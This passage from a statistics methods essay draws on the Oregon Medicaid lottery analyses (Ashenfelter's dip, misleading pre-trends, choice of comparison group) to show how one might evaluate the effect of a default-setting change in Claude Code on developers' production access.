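Most of the error came from the slope. The basic model estimates an immediate drop of 0.000828 visits per person in each two-week period, and a slope change of −0.000300. Added up over the 41 periods after the lottery, these give

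41 × (−0.000828) + (0 + 1 + … + 40) × (−0.000300) ≈ −0.034 − 0.246 = −0.280.

The change in slope therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the false effect. The regression estimated a rising trend in visits before the lottery and projected it 19 months ahead, to a level the winners' visits never reached.

The rise probably came from how people joined the list. Sign-up began in January 2008, and Baicker and Svoronos think hospitals encouraged uninsured emergency patients to enter. The list therefore contained many people who had just been ill and whose visits would have fallen anyway. Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after a study of job training in which people's earnings fell shortly before they enrolled. Plain before-and-after comparisons did better in Oregon because they don't use the trend, which was misleading there. They would do worse where the trend is real, as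 with the growing use of allow-rules in Claude Code.

### What Oregon means for a safeguard launch

Nobody had to sign up for the August switch, so the full set of affected accounts should contain no such spike. But an analyst can create one by selecting accounts that were busy just before the launch. In the earlier example, developers use production systems in 30% of sessions during a release and 6% at other times. If half the selected accounts were in the middle of a release in the last week before the launch, the selected group would average 18% that week. The average would then drift back to the usual 12%, and users would seem to have become more careful even though their habits hadn't changed.

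The analyst can avoid this by selecting accounts based on their activity several weeks before the baseline begins and keeping them in the study even if they later become inactive. No choice of selection date solves the problem with people who chose to turn auto mode on between March and August, because they are more like the Oregon volunteers.

Modelling the sign-up period separately removed most of the false decrease in Oregon, which supports ending the Claude Code baseline before the announcement. But it did not recover the true increase. With a standard error of 0.083, the estimate could not be distinguished from zero.

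A shorter follow-up reduces the error caused by a wrong trend. If the estimated slope is wrong by a fixed amount per period, the average effect is wrong by 20 times that amount over 41 periods, but by only 5.5 times over 12. The end date can also affect results in real data. Baicker and Svoronos used yearly figures for the whole of Oregon, with 2008 as the date of the change. They found a large and significant downward change in slope when the data ended in 2010, but it disappeared when they added three more years.

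They also propose a check that could have given warning. Software searches the whole series for the date with the strongest break, instead of testing only the known launch date. In Oregon, that date was 31 December 2007, when sign-up was about to begin. A second procedure found 11 significant breaks before the lottery and 6 after it, which suggests that the series was too unstable to project.

### Trials that included comparison groups

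Interrupted time series have done better elsewhere than in Oregon. Baicker and Svoronos describe earlier work by Fretheim and colleagues, who re-analysed nine randomised trials of measures such as computer alerts and educational material in health facilities. In eight, the interrupted time series largely agreed with the trial. In the ninth, the two agreed after the researchers added a comparison group that had not been chosen at random.

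That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted two results as agreeing if their 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and wide intervals overlap easily. One of the Oregon failures would pass that test. The version that models the sign-up period has an interval from about −0.23 to 0.09, and the lottery's runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. These overlap, even though the first estimate shows a fall and the lottery's shows a rise.

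Baicker and Svoronos suggest asking instead whether the gap between the estimates would count as a meaningful effect if a programme had produced it. They also expect the method to work better for changes inside a few facilities, where researchers can find out what else happened, than for policies covering a whole population. A new default for every subscriber is closer to a population-wide policy.

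A comparison group helps only if it shares the pattern that would distort a before-and-after comparison. In Oregon, the people who lost the lottery met this condition because they had joined the same list at the same time as the winners. Ordinary Portland residents would have been unsuitable because their visits did not spike before the lottery.

Job-training research shows how the choice of comparison group can distort estimates. Baicker and Svoronos recount that in 1986 Robert LaLonde compared participants in a randomised training programme with people from national surveys instead of the real control group. Even after he controlled for age, education and race, the estimated effects on earnings differed greatly from those in the experiment. Later researchers came much closer by matching participants with more similar people, but another study found that the improvement depended heavily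 on which characteristics and which participants they had used.

Critics of LaLonde's comparison pointed out that the survey respondents lived in different places from the trainees. For Claude Code, this is another reason to prefer Team organisations that kept manual approval as a comparison group over an unrelated product, even if that product's past data fit better. The review by Baicker and Svoronos covers tests of matching, time series and a few other designs, but not synthetic controls, so it offers no direct evidence on how well a weighted average of donors would have done.

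### A test a firm can run on its own records

A software company can test these methods on its own data instead of relying on evidence from hospitals, because many features reach users through randomised experiments. For each past experiment, the analyst sets aside the control group, estimates the effect with the planned regression or synthetic control, and compares the result with the experimental estimate. To judge whether a gap between the two estimates could be due to chance, Baicker and Svoronos resampled both data sets 1,000 times and measured how much the gap varied.

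The old experiments should use the same measure and a similar number of weeks. Even then, they will probably make the method look too good, because a minor feature tested on a random half of users attracts no press coverage and no rush before the deadline.

Suppose ten such tests showed that the comparison with API customers typically missed the true effect on write access by 0.5 points. That figure includes both weekly noise and the errors that a standard error leaves out. The estimate of 0.775 points in the invented series is about twice its calculated standard error of 0.38, but it would be only about 1.5 times the method's typical error in those tests.
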